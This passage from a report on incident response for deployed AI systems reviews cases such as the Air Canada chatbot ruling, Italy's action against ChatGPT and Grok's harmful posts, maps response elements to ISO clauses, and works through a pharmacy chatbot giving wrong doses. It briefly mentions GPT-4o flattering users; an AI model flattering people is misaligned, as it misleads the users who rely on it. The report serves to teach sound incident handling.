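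Telling someone about an error also doesn't put it right. Popchanovska and colleagues include the case of an Air Canada customer who was wrongly told by the airline's chatbot that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. A representative admitted the mistake, and the airline planned to update the chatbot for future customers, but it refused a refund to the one who had already relied on the answer. A tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay him about C$812, rejecting its defence that the chatbot was legally distinct from the company and responsible for what it told customers.

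Regulators can also force a slow company to act. In 2023, a data breach exposed ChatGPT users' conversations and payment information. Italy's data protection authority temporarily stopped OpenAI from processing Italian users' data and gave the company 20 days to report what it had done in response. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy, fixed several of the violations, and reopened the service.

### Review: explanations that changed

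All three companies that published an early explanation later changed or contradicted it. An OpenAI employee announced an "antidote" to GPT-4o's flattery, but the company later traced the problem to training. xAI and Musk gave three explanations for Grok's antisemitic posts. Anthropic first described its incidents as mostly an operational failure and later also blamed its models' behaviour.

The risk of mistakes in an early report does not justify withholding it. Sidhu and colleagues propose that each report state whether it is an initial, follow-up or final one, and mark each entry as known, estimated or unknown. Such labels would have suited Anthropic's first account.

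### What outsiders could check

Outsiders could often check what an AI system did. The New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate counted Grok's images separately, by different methods. Hugging Face had its own record of the break-in, and METR read some of the agents' messages.

Decisions inside the companies are much harder to check. Only xAI can establish who changed Grok's instructions in May 2025, and only OpenAI can explain why the warning from May 2026 went no further. In the Tumbler Ridge case, the executives' motives are still disputed.

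The evidence for wider containment is therefore stronger than the evidence about why managers hesitated.

### The contents of a documented procedure

The table lists what a procedure should contain. Each element is based on a clause in an ISO standard where a suitable one exists, though its meaning is often broader than in the standard.

| Element | What it must state | ISO clause it borrows from | Case that shows why it matters |
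|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The response starts when an output causes harm or creates a risk of it, even if it breaks no written rule | ISO/IEC 27001, control 5.25 | GPT-4o's flattery, which no launch test measured |
| Reporting routes | Where staff, users and strangers can report harm, and how soon a person reads each report | ISO/IEC 27001, control 6.8; ISO/IEC 42001, A.3.3 and A.8.3 | Allan Brooks, who got general advice in reply to a serious complaint |
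| Event register | Where staff log every alert and complaint, and that responders search the log before restarting anything | ISO/IEC 27001, control 5.25 | OpenAI's warnings from May and June 2026, unknown to the leaders of the July response |
| Roles | Who assesses, who commands, who may restrict or restore a system, and who replaces them at night | ISO/IEC 27001, control 5.24 | Grok's image edits, which continued for 16 days although xAI could silence the account |
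| Severity | Levels that reflect how badly people could be hurt, with a time limit for each | ISO/IEC 27001, control 5.25; ISO/IEC 27035-1 | The alert of 27 June 2026, after which OpenAI's test kept running |
| Evidence | What to save before changing anything, and how long to keep logs | ISO/IEC 27001, controls 5.28 and 8.15; ISO/IEC 42001, A.6.2.8 | Rebecca Green's letter, whose error the urologist could not trace |
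| Containment | What each off switch stops, and which other versions may share the fault | ISO 9001, clause 8.7; ISO/IEC 27001, control 5.26 | Grok's private conversations, which stayed open in July 2025 |
| Known faults | Who may leave a faulty system running, for how long and with what warning to users | ISO 9001, clause 8.7 (concession) | The earlier GPT-4o that OpenAI restored, which also flattered users |
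| Telling people affected | Who contacts them, how soon, and how to put right what has already happened | ISO 9001, clause 8.7; ISO/IEC 42001, A.8.4 | The organisations that had not noticed Anthropic's models in their systems |
| Telling authorities | Contacts, legal deadlines, thresholds, and who may overrule a recommendation to report, in writing | ISO/IEC 27001, control 5.5 | OpenAI's decision not to tell the police about Jesse Van Rootselaar |
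| Corrective action | Who removes the cause, by when, and where else to look for it | ISO 9001, clause 10.2 | Harmful instructions that reached Grok by different routes in May and July 2025 |
| Verification and closure | How many tests to run, how long to watch the system, and who may declare the incident over | ISO 9001, clauses 8.7 and 10.2 | Google's health summaries, which reappeared for reworded searches |
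| Review | When to publish updates, and how to mark uncertain facts | ISO/IEC 27001, control 5.27; ISO 9001, management review | Anthropic's revised explanation |
| Drills | How often to practise, including at a weekend and without an attacker in the story | None of the clauses above; the response plans for AI recommend drills | Complaints and alerts that reached OpenAI at weekends |

The evidence for most of these elements comes from incidents in which they were missing or failed, which is weaker than a comparison of companies with and without such procedures. The elements that cost little, such as a register and a list of off switches, are worth adopting anyway. A company should test expensive ones, such as a large team of reviewers, against its own record of incidents.

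A small organisation can keep the document short. For a clinic with one AI scribe, two pages might be enough. They would name the person in charge and a deputy, explain how to turn the scribe off and save a copy of the faulty note, and give the supplier's emergency number. They would also state who phones the patient and who checks other patients' letters.

### A worked example: wrong doses after an update

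Suppose the pharmacy chain's chatbot now answers 40,000 questions a day, and 2% of them, or 800, are about doses. At 9 a.m. on Monday, an update makes it read weights in pounds as if they were kilograms. A mother types that her daughter weighs 44 pounds (20 kilograms) and gets the dose for a child of 44 kilograms. One dose question in 20 gives the weight in pounds, so the chatbot gives 40 wrong dose answers a day.

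**Detection.** If one parent in 40 notices the error and complains, the pharmacy gets about one complaint a day. Suppose the first complaint arrives at 9 a.m. on Tuesday and nobody reads it until 9 p.m. By then the fault has run for 36 hours and, if questions arrive at a steady rate, produced 60 wrong answers.

The pharmacy could instead have a pharmacist check the first 60 dose answers after every update. Those answers arrive within two hours. The chance that at least one of them is wrong is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. If the pharmacist finishes checking them at 3 p.m. on Monday, the fault will have run for six hours and produced ten wrong answers.

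The sample has to contain only dose answers. Only one in 1,000 of all the chatbot's answers is wrong, so a random sample of 60 from the whole day's answers would have about a 6% chance of including an error.

The duty pharmacist gives the incident the highest severity level as soon as she confirms one wrong dose, because a child could take too much medicine today and other parents may have received similar answers. Whether there are ten wrong answers or 60 affects how many staff she calls in, but not the level. The procedure allows one hour for containment.

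**Containment.** Engineers save a copy of the updated version, then switch off dose answers in the app and on the website and display a pharmacist's phone number. If this takes the full hour, parents receive about two more wrong answers. Cutting the hour to 15 minutes would spare roughly one parent a wrong answer, while finding the fault after six hours instead of 36 would spare 50. This pharmacy should therefore put any extra money into faster detection.

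The phone line can't replace the chatbot for long. If all 800 people call and each call takes four minutes, answering them takes about 53 hours of work a day, or nearly seven pharmacists. The team therefore prepares to roll the chatbot back to the previous version, but first tests whether that version handles pounds correctly.

**Tracing and telling users.** The table is based on the assumptions that the pharmacy has contact details for 70% of users and that checking an answer takes one minute.

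| | Found after 6 hours | Found after 36 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 10 | 60 |
| Dose answers to check | 200 | 1,200 |
| Time to check them all | 3 hours 20 minutes | 20 hours |
| Parents with a wrong dose whom staff can contact | 7 | 42 |
| Parents with a wrong dose whom staff can't contact | 3 | 18 |

A child may be due another dose within a few hours, so the pharmacy can't wait 20 hours for a complete list. It immediately messages everyone it can reach who received a dose answer, which is 140 people in the first case and 840 in the second. Most of them got the right dose, and a frightening message could lead a parent to withhold medicine a child needs, so the message asks them to check the label or phone a pharmacist before giving the next dose.

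Meanwhile, a search of the logs for "pounds" and "lb" finds most of the wrong answers within minutes. Pharmacists first phone the parents who received these answers, ask what the child has taken and arrange medical help if needed. They then read the remaining dose answers, because some parents will have misspelt the unit or written the weight in another way. If the pharmacy has no contact details for some parents, it puts a notice in the app and at its shop counters. Staff also warn the company that supplied the chatbot, and a lawyer checks whether the pharmacy has to report the incident.

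Engineers fix the update so that the chatbot converts pounds to kilograms and repeats the weight to the parent. They also add a program that blocks any dose not listed in an approved table for that weight.

By the rule of three, 3,000 correct answers in a row would show that fewer than one in 1,000 is wrong. But if the team picks 3,000 dose questions at random, only about 150 will give the weight in pounds. For those questions, the test rules out only failure rates above 2%, which still allows up to 0.8 wrong answers a day. A separate test with 3,000 questions in pounds lowers that limit to 0.04 a day, or one every 25 days. The team needs both tests, because the one in pounds doesn't cover other dose questions. It runs them on the previous version before the rollback and on the repaired update before its release. Software can mark most of the answers against the approved table, and pharmacists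 check a sample of its marking.

**Closure.** The chief pharmacist, who did not work on the repair, closes the incident when the file shows that:

- staff have spoken to every parent they could trace and recorded how many they could not
- the repaired chatbot has passed both tests with the temporary block removed
- pharmacists have checked 3,000 live dose answers without finding an error, which takes just under four days at 800 a day
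- questions in pounds and the check of the first 60 dose answers are now part of every update
- a named person will search the logs for the same fault in a month

If the pharmacy found the fault after 36 hours and never reached 18 of the parents, the file should list the number of children harmed as "unknown", even if every family the staff reached reports a healthy child.
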